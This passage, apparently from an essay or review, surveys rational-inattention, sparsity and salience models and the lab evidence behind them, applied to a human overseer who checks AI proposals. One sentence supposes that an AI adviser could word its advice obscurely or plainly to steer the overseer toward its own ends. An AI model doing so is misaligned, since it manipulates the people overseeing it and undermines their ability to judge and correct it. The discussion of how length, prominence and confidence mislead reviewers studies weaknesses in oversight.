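| 70% | 90% | 0.325 | 0.106 |

Equal accuracy has the lower Shannon cost, but doing worse on the close cases and better on the clear ones has the lower neighbourhood cost, because equal accuracy requires an abrupt change between 49 and 51. At the optimum in this example, the odds that she is right at 60 are the square of the odds at 51. If she is right 80% of the time at 51 (odds of 4 to 1), she is right 94% of the time at 60 (16 to 1).

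When the state can take any value on a scale, the neighbourhood cost becomes an average of Fisher information, a statistical measure of how well an observation separates a value from those just beside it. If p(t) is the probability of approving at value t, and q(t) is the prior, the cost is proportional to

∫ q(t) p′(t)² / [p(t)(1 − p(t))] dt

The slope p′(t) is squared, so abrupt changes take a lot of attention. If all values are equally likely, squeezing the same rise in approvals into half the range doubles the attention required. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2026) proves that if all values are equally likely and the payoff from approving rises along the scale, the best response is S-shaped unless the person learns nothing.

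### Costs from repeated checks

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *The Cost of Information*, start instead from the cost of running tests. They assume that two independent tests cost as much together as they do separately, and that a test which works half the time, and otherwise reveals nothing, costs half as much as one that always works. They also assume that equally informative tests cost the same and that small changes in a test don't make its cost jump. The cost must then be

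cost = Σ_{i,j} β_ij D(P_i ‖ P_j)

P_i is the distribution of test results in state i. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how strongly the results favour state i over state j on average when i is true. The weight β_ij is larger when the two states are harder to tell apart.

Suppose a proposal is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and one quick check gives the right answer 80% of the time. The table shows the cost of higher reliability as a multiple of the cost of that check.

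| Reliability | Shannon cost | Constant marginal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| 99.9% | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| 100% | 3.6 | No finite cost |

Under the Shannon cost, an endless series of checks would cost only 3.6 times as much as the first check. That is hard to believe if each check takes another five minutes.

For quantities on a scale, Pomatto and colleagues derive weights of κ/(i − j)², where κ is a constant. Telling 50 green dots from 51 then costs 1,600 times as much as telling 50 from 90 with the same reliability. In their example, national income per head is between $20,000 and $80,000. Learning whether it is above $50,000 has a total weight of about 22κ, while learning whether it is an even number has a total weight of about 148,033κ. Under the Shannon cost, the two questions are equally hard.

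The weights can also differ by direction. One needed file on a deletion list shows that the proposal is harmful, but showing that it is harmless requires checking every file. Pomatto and colleagues make the same point by noting that one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it.

This approach also predicts that people will stop checking an improving AI much sooner than the Shannon model predicts. The five-minute skim described earlier conveys 0.163 bits when 10% of proposals are harmful but only 0.019 bits when 1% are, so its Shannon cost falls by 88% even though the overseer reads the same pages for the same five minutes. Under constant marginal cost, the skim costs the same in both cases but is worth less when harm is rare. With a payoff of 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake, the highest price at which the overseer reads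 at all falls by about half in the Shannon model, from 0.455 to 0.218, and by a factor of about sixteen under constant marginal cost with equal weights in both directions.

It is far from certain that this condition holds. Pomatto and colleagues say they are modelling the cost of generating information, such as what a newspaper spends on reporting, and not the reader's effort. Their cost model clearly suits an overseer who runs tests on the servers. It suits a reader to the extent that reading resembles repeated sampling, as when she keeps looking back at a crowded chart.

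### Attention to one variable at a time

Xavier Gabaix's sparsity model is simpler than any of these. In the basic framework of Gabaix (2018), in *Behavioral Inattention*, a person perceives each variable x_i as

m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x_i^d

where x_i^d is a default value that comes to mind without thought, and m_i is her attention to the variable, from 0 for none to 1 for full attention. She then acts as if the perceived values were true. The sparsity model adds the idea that more important variables get more attention, and that minor ones may get none. Across the studies that Gabaix surveys, many of which concern taxes and charges that are easy to overlook, the average estimate of m is 0.44.

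Like the overseer setting several quantities in the Shannon model, this person responds too little to what she reads. But the Shannon overseer's mistakes are partly random, whereas in the sparsity model the same report always produces the same decision. The default can also introduce an error. It may be the average of past values, but Gabaix notes that it may also be a truncated number, such as $10 for a price of $10.85.

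The sparsity and Shannon models differ most when one decision depends on several variables. Suppose log files grow by 10 units and backups shrink by 10, so the storage budget should stay the same. In the sparsity model, an overseer who assumes no change by default, and whose attention is 0.8 to logs and 0.5 to backups, perceives changes of +8 and −5 and raises the budget by 3. In the Shannon model, she would look for the net change directly. Maćkowiak and colleagues make this comparison with two prices and their difference. The sparsity model takes the list of variables as given, so it fits best when the report presents the figures separately and the overseer has to combine them herself.

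### Near misses and format

When only two states are possible and they share a neighbourhood, the neighbourhood cost is the Shannon cost with a multiplier that depends on how similar the states are. We can therefore reuse the earlier results for a queue in which 10% of proposals are harmful. If the harmful proposals look obviously wrong, the multiplier might be 0.2 per nat, and the overseer catches 94% of them. If they closely resemble harmless ones, the multiplier might be 1, and she catches none. Doubling the stakes on every decision would then lower the multiplier only to 0.5 relative to the payoffs, which is still above her cutoff of 0.455, so she would continue to approve everything.

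So people can miss an error that closely resembles the right answer, even when the error matters a great deal. Such errors often do little harm, as with a storage estimate that is 1% too low. But a small visible difference can also have large consequences, as when two swapped digits make a file path point to the customer database.

How hard it is to tell two cases apart depends on how similar they look to her, so the format of the report affects her decisions even if the facts stay the same. A scatter of 49 green and 51 red dots is hard to judge, but the sentence "49 of 100 checks passed" is easy. Zhang suggests measuring this effect by keeping incentives and prior beliefs fixed and looking for changes in the response curve. For example, a researcher could show overseers the same cases as charts and as numbers, and compare how sharply approvals change around the threshold.

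Format can also affect which option she picks. Walker-Jones considers an investor choosing between two businesses with the same prospects, one local and easy to learn about, the other foreign and harder. The investor pays more attention to the local one, so she is more likely to choose it when both are good and less likely when both are bad. If an AI describes one repair plainly and an equally promising one obscurely, the overseer is likely to favour the plain one when both would work and avoid it when neither would. An adviser that knows this could word its advice to suit its own ends.

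These predictions for AI output are extrapolations, because the measures of how hard things are to tell apart come from theory and simple perceptual tasks. It is harder to say how different two paragraphs are than how different two numbers of dots are.

### The Shannon side's reply

Defenders of the Shannon cost accept much of this but say that it applies to badly presented information. Maćkowiak and colleagues don't expect entropy to fit people counting objects on a screen. They argue that if the screen showed the counts as numbers, 49 balls against 51 would be no harder to judge than 10 against 90. On this reading, the Shannon cost describes an ideal, and the gap between it and a real reader's performance shows how much a better format could help.

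Polson and Zantedeschi (2025), in *Rational Inattention: A Bayesian Predictive Approach*, offer a more formal defence of mutual information. They consider a person who reports probabilities and receives a score that rewards honest forecasts. They show that mutual information is the only measure of information that stays consistent when someone divides the states more finely. This is a good reason to use it for judging forecasts, but it doesn't establish that human effort follows the same measure.

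Many of the Shannon model's predictions also hold under other costs. The two views make especially similar predictions in the earlier example of a single normally distributed quantity, such as storage needs. Under the Fisher-information cost, as in the Shannon model, the overseer gets an estimate with normally distributed noise, or ignores the quantity if it matters too little.

Even here, the Shannon cost grows with the logarithm of precision, while the Fisher-information cost grows in proportion to precision. If the stakes quadruple, an overseer with the Shannon cost reads until the remaining variance falls to a quarter of what it was, while an overseer with the Fisher-information cost only halves it. When a report covers several related quantities, the Shannon overseer learns only about the one that affects her decision. Hébert and Woodford find that under their cost she also learns about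 quantities that are merely correlated with it, so an overseer who only has to set the storage budget would also learn something about backup times.

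## Third view: attention is drawn by prominent features and habits

In the first two views, the overseer decides what to read by weighing the value of information against the attention it takes. Suppose the AI's report opens with a red banner announcing three warnings about harmless formatting errors, while the sentence about the only copy of a backup is in plain text on page 31. The banner may take up much of her five minutes, even though she doesn't care about formatting.

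Psychologists call attention directed (top-down) when a person's goals guide it, and captured (bottom-up) when something in the surroundings draws it automatically. In *Salience*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2022) classify both rational inattention and Gabaix's sparsity model as theories of directed attention. They agree that people can focus remarkably well on what matters to them, as when parents keep track of their children in a crowded playground. But they argue that salient features compete with people's goals for attention and sometimes override them, even in important decisions.

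### Captured and directed attention

Bordalo and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which people looked for a red letter T. When all the other letters were blue Ls, people found the T very quickly, and adding more Ls hardly slowed them down. When the others were a mix of blue Ts and red Ls, nothing stood out, and people had to check the letters one by one. The first result suggests that the brain registers contrast across a whole scene before a person decides where to look.

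Stronger evidence of capture comes from tasks in which the salient object is irrelevant to the task. *Signal suppression makes search less effortful* describes the standard version, in which people look for a diamond among circles. They take longer to find it when one of the circles has a unique colour.

Psychologists have argued for about thirty years over how automatically salient objects capture attention. The odd circle seems to capture attention only when people are looking for anything that stands out. *Parallel or clump-wise serial?* notes that capture can weaken if the task makes them look for one specific feature. *The Attentional Capture Debate* discusses a compromise by Gaspelin and Luck, who hold that salient objects always pull at attention but that people can suppress the pull. A rival explanation is that people doing a hard search narrow their attention so much that the distractor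 never registers as salient. In *A Critique of the Attentional Window Account of Capture Failures*, Gaspelin, Egeth and Luck (2023) reply that in many of these experiments people still took in enough detail to guide them to the target.

If these results carry over from coloured shapes to documents, the overseer's instructions affect how easily the banner distracts her. It may distract her little if she is looking for something specific, such as what the report says about backups, but it is most likely to capture her attention if she is told to look for "anything odd".

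### Salience theory

Bordalo and colleagues turned these ideas into a model of choice. In the version for consumers, which Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2013), in *Salience and Consumer Choice*, set out, a feature of an option stands out when it differs from the average of that feature across the options. Their main example of a contrast function is

σ(a, ā) = |a − ā| / (a + ā)

where a is the option's value on the feature and ā is the average. Contrast rises as the option moves away from the average. It falls if the same amount is added to every option, so a $10 difference is more noticeable between cheap goods than between expensive ones.

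The person then overweights the salient feature, which is the one with the higher contrast. The salient feature gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ), where δ is between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 she weighs both correctly, and as δ approaches 0 she comes to ignore the less salient one.

Their example is a shopper who thinks a French wine is 50% better than an Australian one. In a store the wines cost $20 and $10, and in a restaurant they cost $60 and $50. Suppose she has decided to buy one of them and values the French wine at $30 and the Australian at $20, and that δ = 0.5.

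| | Store | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast in price (French, Australian) | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Contrast in quality (French, Australian) | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| Salient feature | Price | Quality |
| Weighted quality minus weighted price (French, Australian) | −6.7, 0 | 0, −6.7 |
| Choice | Australian | French |

The French wine is worth $10 more to her and costs $10 more in both places, so she would be indifferent each time if she weighted price and quality correctly. The Shannon model can't explain the switch, because only payoff differences matter in that model, and they are the same in both places. She also has nothing left to learn, since she knows both prices and both qualities. Higher stakes wouldn't help her either, because if every price and quality were a thousand times larger, the contrasts and her choices would be the same.

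Adding an option can also change what stands out. In one experiment, most people preferred a good toaster at $20 to a somewhat better one at $30, but switched to the $30 toaster when the researchers added a marginally better one at $50. Under the formula, adding the third toaster lowers the $30 toaster's price contrast from 0.09 to 0.05. An overseer might likewise find a costly repair more acceptable if the AI also lists an even costlier one.

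Later versions of the theory add memory. People compare what they see with what they remember as normal, so a surprising value stands out even if nothing beside it does. Features that aren't on display may not come to mind. If a report includes a lot about disk space saved, the overseer may not think to ask whether anyone still needs the files.

### Evidence that people don't choose what to notice

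The best evidence for this view comes from people who already have the information and don't use it. American shoppers tend to neglect sales tax when shelf prices exclude it, but they report the tax accurately when asked. A defender of rational inattention could answer that the tax is too small to be worth thinking about while shopping.

That answer is less convincing for choices that people go on to reverse. Bordalo and colleagues cite research finding that catalogue shoppers order more cold-weather clothing on very cold days and are more likely to return those orders. Other researchers found that people buy more health insurance on days of heavy air pollution, and that many buyers cancel when the air clears. One day's weather is very weak evidence of how useful a coat will be over several winters, but a cold day makes it easy to think of warmth and forget the clothes one already has.

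Habit has a similar effect. Gabaix notes that psychologists describe acting on a default value as an automatic or habitual response. He also cites evidence that buyers at car auctions give too little weight to the later digits of a car's mileage. An overseer who has approved hundreds of reports after reading only the first page may do the same with the next one, without considering whether she should read further.

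### Where people look in AI output

An overseer reading AI output can see several possible cues before she has judged whether the content is right: where a statement appears, how long the explanation is, how smoothly it reads, how sure it sounds and how the page is laid out.

The position of text on a screen affects how much attention it gets. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) recorded the gaze and mouse movements of people reading responses from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. On average, readers gave more attention to the early part of a response than to the rest. When two responses appeared side by side, readers concentrated on the opening words of the right one and around the top middle of the left one, which they read faster.

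Readers may still be choosing to concentrate on early text, since writers often put the main point first. Gaze records don't show why someone looked. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read pairs of responses and picked the better one. Reading patterns differed between chosen and rejected responses, but people may read a response differently because they already like it.

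Long looks are ambiguous too. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), people's eyes stopped more often on the main text when a label attributed it to AI, which suggests that the label made them more careful. They also looked longer at text that a language model had actually written. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) reviews an earlier comparison that also found longer fixations on AI text, but the explanation there was that the text was harder to process.

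### Length and stated confidence

To find out whether a cue misleads people, researchers have to vary it separately from the quality of the answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied length and stated confidence this way. They had language models explain their answers to exam and trivia questions in nine styles, combining three lengths with three degrees of confidence. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest, at about nine words, gave only the answer and the model's stated confidence in it (sure, somewhat sure or not sure).

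Each of 179 people saw 40 questions, with one style of explanation for each, and estimated the probability that the model's answer was correct. They were more confident in answers that sounded more certain. They were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long explanations.

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data favoured no real difference by about four to one.

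The models' probabilities were more informative than their explanations. In a separate experiment, 122 people who read the models' ordinary explanations judged which answers were correct with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, while the probabilities the models assigned to their answers had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the explanation's wording happened to match the model's confidence, those ratings were better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The models are old, but the experiment is mainly about readers, and its finding about length doesn't depend on how good the answers are.

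In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an explanation after an AI's prediction raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared people who could check an AI's answers only against a PDF with people who also had an explanation from a language model. The second group accepted more answers, detected errors less well, and trusted the AI more, although they didn't rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the PDF.

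Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people process explanations shallowly and use length as a simple sign of accuracy. This fits the third view, but nobody had told the participants that length was unrelated to accuracy, and they had no feedback from which to learn it.

### The rational reply

A defender of rational inattention can argue that judging a report by its length is sensible if length has been a good guide in the past. A person who writes a long and specific account of a problem usually knows something about it, and checking the length is much faster than reading the report.

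The overseer in the earlier example gains 10 from rejecting a harmful proposal and 1 from approving a harmless one, and she averages 1.0 by rejecting everything unread. Suppose half the reports are long, and 5% of the proposals with long reports are harmful, compared with 15% of those with short reports. Without reading any reports, she should approve the proposals with long ones and reject the rest, which raises her average to 1.225.

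The policy becomes a mistake if the AI changes how it writes and she doesn't notice.

| Share harmful (long reports, short reports) | Average payoff if she goes by length | Average payoff if she rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 1.225 | 1.0 |
| 10%, 10% | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 15%, 5% | 0.675 | 1.0 |

Such a change is plausible, because a company that trains a model on what people like may get longer explanations whether or not they are more accurate. In the second row, though, she loses only 0.05 per proposal by relying on length. Even a rational overseer might be slow to give up a useless cue, because she would gain little by learning that it is useless. She loses much more by relying on a misleading cue, as in the third row.

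Some psychologists make a similar argument about why salient things capture attention. *Top-Down Prioritization of Salient Items May Produce the So-Called Stimulus-Driven Capture* suggests that people have a permanent goal of noticing salient things, which competes with their goals of the moment. Noticing sudden changes helps people avoid danger, so the permanent goal could be worth having even if it sometimes distracts them. Bordalo and colleagues mention the broader idea that mental shortcuts make the best long-run use of a limited brain, but they think it is not yet clear whether this idea can explain contrast, surprise and prominence together.

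### Does a cue lose its pull?

The two accounts predict different behavior once people have good reason to know that a cue is uninformative. People should stop using the cue if they were treating it as evidence, but if it captures their attention, it should keep affecting them for as long as it stands out. These predictions differ most in the pure versions of each view, since Bordalo and colleagues accept that learning can reduce distraction, as it does for experienced drivers.

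Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested how people learn to use an AI's stated confidence. On each of 50 trials, 200 participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots. An AI then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence as a percentage, and the participants judged whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time, and participants found out after every trial whether they had judged correctly.

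| How the AI stated its confidence | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who had the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Li and Steyvers estimate that participants at first assumed an AI reporting 50% confidence would be right about 65% of the time, and that those with the overconfident AI had lowered this to about 13% by the end. People behave this way when they treat an AI's confidence as evidence and revise their view of what it means.

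The reversed condition was much harder. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of its participants failed to exceed 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in the other conditions. Even these participants had, on average, stopped treating high confidence as a good sign, but they had not yet begun to treat it as a bad one.

Fluency had a more persistent effect in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, an experiment by Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025). They showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of short texts, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which was easier to read and which the person had written. Participants found the AI's text easier in about 70% of pairs, but they tended to assume that the easier text was the human one. One group got feedback after each of 17 pairs, and the other got none until the end. Accuracy was 65% with feedback and 55% without.

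Without feedback, people's odds of being right were 7.9 times as high when the human text seemed easier to read as when the AI text did. With feedback, the ratio was 3.4. Feedback reduced the influence of other stereotypes more. Four of the eight measures of style, including how formal or static the text was, influenced people without feedback, while only one had a detectable effect on those with feedback. The 3.4 is an average over the whole session, including early pairs when people had learned little, so the effect of readability might not last with longer practice. The task was also to identify the author, and people might use readability differently when judging whether a statement is true.

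Neither experiment made its cue completely uninformative. Stated confidence was an excellent guide in all four of Li and Steyvers's conditions once people had learned to interpret it, and readability was misleading in the Czech experiment. A more direct test would be to repeat the experiment on explanation length while telling participants that the length is random, paying them for accuracy and giving them feedback for long enough to learn. If long explanations still raised their confidence at the end, the rational reply would be much harder to defend.

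An overseer at work has far less chance to learn than these participants did. She may not find out that she approved the deletion of a needed backup until someone tries to restore it months later, and she may never find out which of her rejections were mistakes. Li and Steyvers expect that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. Without feedback, an overseer could go on making the same mistakes for years, whether she uses length as evidence or it captures her attention.

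## Do people pay more attention when more is at stake?

An employer who wants the overseer to read more carefully might offer her a bonus for every correct decision. As in the earlier queue example, she will read more if she can process more information by putting in a set amount of effort per bit, but a bonus on every proposal will change nothing if her capacity is fixed. Salience theory gives no particular reason to expect an improvement, since a bonus doesn't make the plain sentence on page 31 any more prominent.

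Laboratory experiments provide good evidence on the first two predictions. Experimenters can't observe attention directly, so they infer it from the pattern of a person's right and wrong choices.

### Two tests for sensible attention

The basic data, which economists call state-dependent choice data, are how often a person takes each action in each state. For the overseer, they would be how often she approves harmless proposals and how often she approves harmful ones. Caplin and Dean derived two tests from such data in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2014; final version 2015).

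The first test is whether a person chose the best action given the information she had. Caplin and Dean call this condition "no improving action switches". Suppose 20% of the proposals the overseer approves are harmful. As in an earlier example, she gains 10 from rejecting a harmful proposal and 1 from approving a harmless one. She earns an average of 0.8 on the proposals she approves, but she would have earned an average of 2 by rejecting them all. She fails the test however little she read, because she could have done better with the information she had.

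The other test is about how a person spreads her attention over different decisions. In Caplin and Dean's example, she faces two problems, each with two equally likely states. In problem A, a correct choice is worth 10 in one state and 20 in the other, and she is right two-thirds of the time. In problem B, a correct choice is worth 10 in both states, and she is right three-quarters of the time.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Total |
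|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff as observed | 10 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Average payoff if she swapped her attention | 11.25 | 6.67 | 17.92 |

She would have done better overall by swapping how she looked at problems A and B. The swap would not have changed her total effort, however much each way of looking took, so no assumption about the effort of paying attention can explain what she did. Caplin and Dean call the condition that rules out such gains "no improving attention cycles". With more than two problems, it applies to every reshuffling of attention among them.

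They prove that if someone's choices pass both tests, there is some cost of attention for which the choices are optimal. This standard is lenient because the cost can take almost any form, including a hard limit on attention, and the person may gather information all at once or step by step. When both states are equally likely and every correct answer earns the same prize, the second test requires only that accuracy does not fall as the prize rises, so someone whose accuracy never changes will pass it.

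An employer could in principle apply both tests to an overseer's record, but someone would have to find out which proposals were harmful, including the rejected ones.

### Four experiments with coloured balls

Dean and Neligh used these tests in four experiments with students in New York (*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, 2023). Each screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the best choice depended on how many were red. Participants knew in advance how likely each number of red balls was, and they made each decision at least 50 times. They had no time limit and could have counted the balls, but very few did. They had to stay until everyone in the session had finished, so hurrying didn't let them leave early. Their mistakes therefore reflect how much effort they were willing to make. The figures for the separate experiments are from Dean and Neligh's 2018 draft, which has the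 same main conclusions as the published article.

One experiment adapted Matějka and McKay's example, in which adding an option makes an existing one more popular. There were either 49 or 51 red balls, with equal odds, and participants faced two problems in random order. In one problem, they chose between a safe option worth 50 points and a second option that, in one version, was worth 40 points with 49 red balls and 52 with 51. Knowing the number of red balls was worth only 1 point on average, so participants had little reason to look closely. The other problem added a third option, worth 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, which made knowing the number worth 26 points on average.

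Across all versions, participants chose the second option on 28% of the screens with 51 red balls when the third option was absent, and on 56% when it was present. This increase would not happen if people got the same noisy impression of a screen whatever they had to decide, because a new option could then only draw choices away from the old ones. It also would not happen if people knew what they saw but their tastes varied at random. The experiment had only 28 participants, but the effect was large, and it was statistically significant for 39% of them individually.

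### How much more accurate people become

In the experiment on incentives, 52 people judged whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. The prize for a correct answer varied between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40. Economists use these points because, under standard theory, a person values 40 points exactly eight times as much as 5, but may not value $40 eight times as much as $5.

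Accuracy rose with the prize, which is consistent with both tests. In the draft, 81% of participants showed no significant violation of either test, 17% violated only the second, and 2% violated only the first.

The Shannon model makes a much more precise prediction. With even odds, the odds of a correct answer are e^{prize/λ}, so accuracy at one prize determines λ and therefore accuracy at every other prize. Making the prize 19 times as large should raise the odds of a correct answer to the 19th power. The accuracies in the table come from *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026), which re-analyzes the published data, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

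| Prize (points) | Actual accuracy | Shannon prediction from accuracy at 5 points | λ that would explain this row (points per nat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.8% | | 7 |
| 40 | 71.2% | 99.6% | 44 |
| 70 | 72.1% | 99.99% | 74 |
| 95 | 75.3% | Over 99.99% | 85 |

λ is supposed to be constant, but it has to rise twelvefold to fit the data. People did respond to the prize. The information in their choices more than doubled, from about 0.08 to 0.19 bits per screen. But the Shannon model predicts that they would make almost no mistakes at 40 points or more, and they still got more than a quarter of those screens wrong.

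Some of this gap could come from averaging over different people. If a third of participants always count the balls and the rest always guess, their combined accuracy is 67% at every prize. This looks like the accuracy of one person who ignores incentives, although each participant fits the Shannon model with a very low or very high λ. Dean and Neligh therefore also made predictions for each person separately. Of 221 comparisons between two prizes, 66 showed a significantly weaker response than the model predicts and 8 a significantly stronger one. *Rational Inattention Lecture 5* (Dean, 2022) reports a less one-sided result from comparing individuals' accuracy at the smallest and largest prizes, with 44% of people responding too weakly and 19% too strongly.

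One way to fix the model is to raise mutual information to a power, so that each extra bit takes more effort than the last. In Dean's estimates for this experiment, the best-fitting power is about 4.2, so absorbing twice as much information takes about 19 times as much effort. Another fix replaces entropy with a different measure of uncertainty and fits almost exactly as well.

These repairs have different implications for an overseer with a reliable AI. If her effort is proportional to mutual information raised to a power above 1, learning a very small amount takes almost no effort, so in theory she always reads a little. If her effort depends instead on the reduction in some other measure of uncertainty, she can still approve everything unread once the AI is reliable enough.

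### Changing the odds

In Dean and Neligh's third experiment, 54 people had to judge whether there were 47 or 53 red balls, for a prize of $10. The probability of one of the two counts was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%. The Shannon model, like many models that measure mental effort differently, predicts that people seek the same confidence whatever these odds are. If the odds alone give them that much confidence, it predicts that they don't look and always choose the likelier count.

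When the two states were equally likely, Dean and Neligh measured each person's confidence, meaning how often she was right if she chose the state that later became more likely. They used this to predict who would stop paying attention. The table covers the people for whom the prediction was statistically clear.

| Probability of the likelier state | Always chose it, among people who should stop looking | Always chose it, among people who should keep looking |
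|---|---|---|
| 60% | 33% | 3% |
| 75% | 46% | 10% |
| 85% | 41% | 14% |

People predicted to stop looking were more likely to stop, but most of them still sometimes chose the other state. Those predicted to keep looking mostly ended up about as confident as before. Only one of six comparisons showed a difference, and it was significant only at the 10% level.

These results somewhat support the idea that people check a reliable AI less, but they don't suggest that everyone stops checking at a sharp cutoff. The participants were told the exact odds, whereas an overseer has to learn from experience how often the AI is wrong.

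Participants generally took the odds into account. Their choices clearly passed the first of Caplin and Dean's tests when the likelier state had a probability of 50%, 60% or 75%. At 85% their choices were right at the boundary of passing, because when they chose the less likely state, they did no better on average than if they had chosen the likelier one.

### Close and distant states

The fourth experiment tested whether similar states are harder to tell apart. Twenty-three people had to say whether a screen had more than 50 red balls, again for a $10 prize. The number of red balls had between 8 and 20 possible values, all equally likely and centred around 50. The prize was the same however close the number was to 50, so the Shannon model predicts equal accuracy on every screen.

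People made more mistakes near 50. On average, their accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points with each ball further from 50. This is strong evidence against the Shannon model, in which only payoffs matter, and it is what we would expect if perceptual distance affects accuracy.

Dean compared several cost functions on the incentive data and these data together, using a standard score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. The Shannon cost scored 1,689. Adding neighbourhoods, which make adjacent numbers harder to tell apart, lowered the score to 738. Replacing entropy with a more flexible measure as well lowered it to 421.

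Neighbourhoods alone can't explain why people respond so weakly to incentives. With only two states, as in the incentive experiment, they just scale the Shannon cost, so the predicted rise in accuracy is equally steep. Pomatto and colleagues' cost for repeated checks predicts a smaller rise, but one that is still too large. If we fit it to the 67% accuracy at 5 points, it predicts about 98% at 95 points, compared with the actual 75%.

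### Testing for a fixed limit

Caplin and Dean's tests allow for fixed capacity, so Caplin and colleagues devised a stricter one. If capacity is fixed, a person could have used the way she looked at the screen for one prize for any other prize, without extra effort. She should therefore never be able to gain by switching to the way she looked at the screen for a different prize. Caplin and colleagues call this condition "no improving switches".

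In the ball experiment, people were right 66.8% of the time for the smallest prize, 5 points, and earned an average of 3.34 points per screen. If they had looked as carefully as they did for the largest prize, 95 points, they would have been right 75.3% of the time and earned 3.77. The gain of 0.43 points is 8.6% of the most they could have earned. A person with a fixed capacity for attention would have looked just as carefully for 5 points as for 95, because doing so would have earned more.

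If concentrating takes effort, people have good reason not to do it for a small gain. The extra accuracy was worth 0.43 points when the prize was 5 and about 8.1 points when it was 95. People made the extra effort only for the larger prize, which suggests that they needed a gain somewhere between those two amounts to find it worthwhile.

Caplin and colleagues applied the test to five tasks from three earlier studies. In one, people saw seven equations and judged whether three or four of them were correct. In another, they saw 24 shapes and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. The last two tasks each had five possible answers.

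| Task | Approximate accuracy, smallest prizes | Approximate accuracy, largest prizes | Reject fixed capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More red or more blue balls | 67% | 75% | Yes |
| Three or four correct equations | 83% | 84% | No |
| More seven-sided or nine-sided shapes | 63% | 68% | Yes |
| Number of dots, from 38 to 42 | 48% | 71% | Yes |
| Size of an angle, from 35 to 55 degrees | 45% | 44% | No |

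The equations may have been too easy to show an effect, since people were already right more than 80% of the time for the smallest prize. The angles were not easy, but larger prizes didn't make people judge them better. Caplin and colleagues suggest that people may already have reached the limit of what they could see, or that further improvement would have taken more effort than the prizes were worth. Someone who is unsure how many dots there are can count them again, but staring at an angle for longer doesn't help much. In the task with shapes, people also responded less to incentives when the two numbers were closer together.

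Overseers do both kinds of task. Checking whether a folder is in the list of backups is like counting dots, and a bonus should make the overseer do it more reliably. Judging whether the AI's account of its reasons sounds right may be more like judging an angle. Nobody has tested that comparison, but if it holds, a bonus would help only where the overseer has something definite to check.

The test rules out a fixed limit on effort for each decision, but not a fixed supply of effort for the whole session. The same people faced all the prizes, so some of them may have saved effort on questions with small prizes to use on questions with large ones. An overseer who did the same would respond to a bonus on selected proposals but not to a bonus on every proposal. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to give some people high stakes and others low stakes for the whole session.

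### Very large stakes

The prizes in the ball experiment were also small. Participants were paid for only one of the 200 questions, so a correct answer at the highest prize was worth 19 cents on average. This probably helps explain why few people counted the 100 balls.

In *Cognitive Biases* (2023), Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave reasoning problems to 1,236 university students in Nairobi and randomly assigned whole sessions to a bonus of either $1.30 or $130 for a correct answer. The larger bonus was more than the median participant's monthly income.

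Students with the larger bonus spent about 40% longer on the problems. Each student faced only one bonus size, so they were not shifting effort from low-bonus questions to high-bonus ones. But the extra time hardly improved their answers. In five of the six tasks, the error rate did not differ significantly between the two bonuses, and even with the larger one it was between 40% and 90%. On the sixth task, a pair of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, students with the larger bonus did slightly better. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers and students trained in experimental economics to predict the results. On average, this group expected the larger bonus to improve performance by 25%.

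In one problem, the students had to say how likely a woman who tests positive for a disease is to have it. The disease affects 1% of women, and the test detects it in 80% of those who have it but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of those who don't. The correct answer is about 7.8%, but most answers were much too high. An overseer who sees a warning about a rare harm has to make the same kind of calculation.

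All the information needed for this problem fits in a few sentences, but a student can reread them several times and still not know how to combine the numbers. Enke and colleagues conclude that people in such cases often lack the right way of looking at the problem, not effort. This result fits the idea that people choose how much attention to pay, because they did pay more when the stakes were higher. But it weakens the assumption that they then use what they have read as Bayes' rule requires. Dean and Neligh's participants came closer to that standard, perhaps because they made the same simple choice dozens of times and never had to state a probability.

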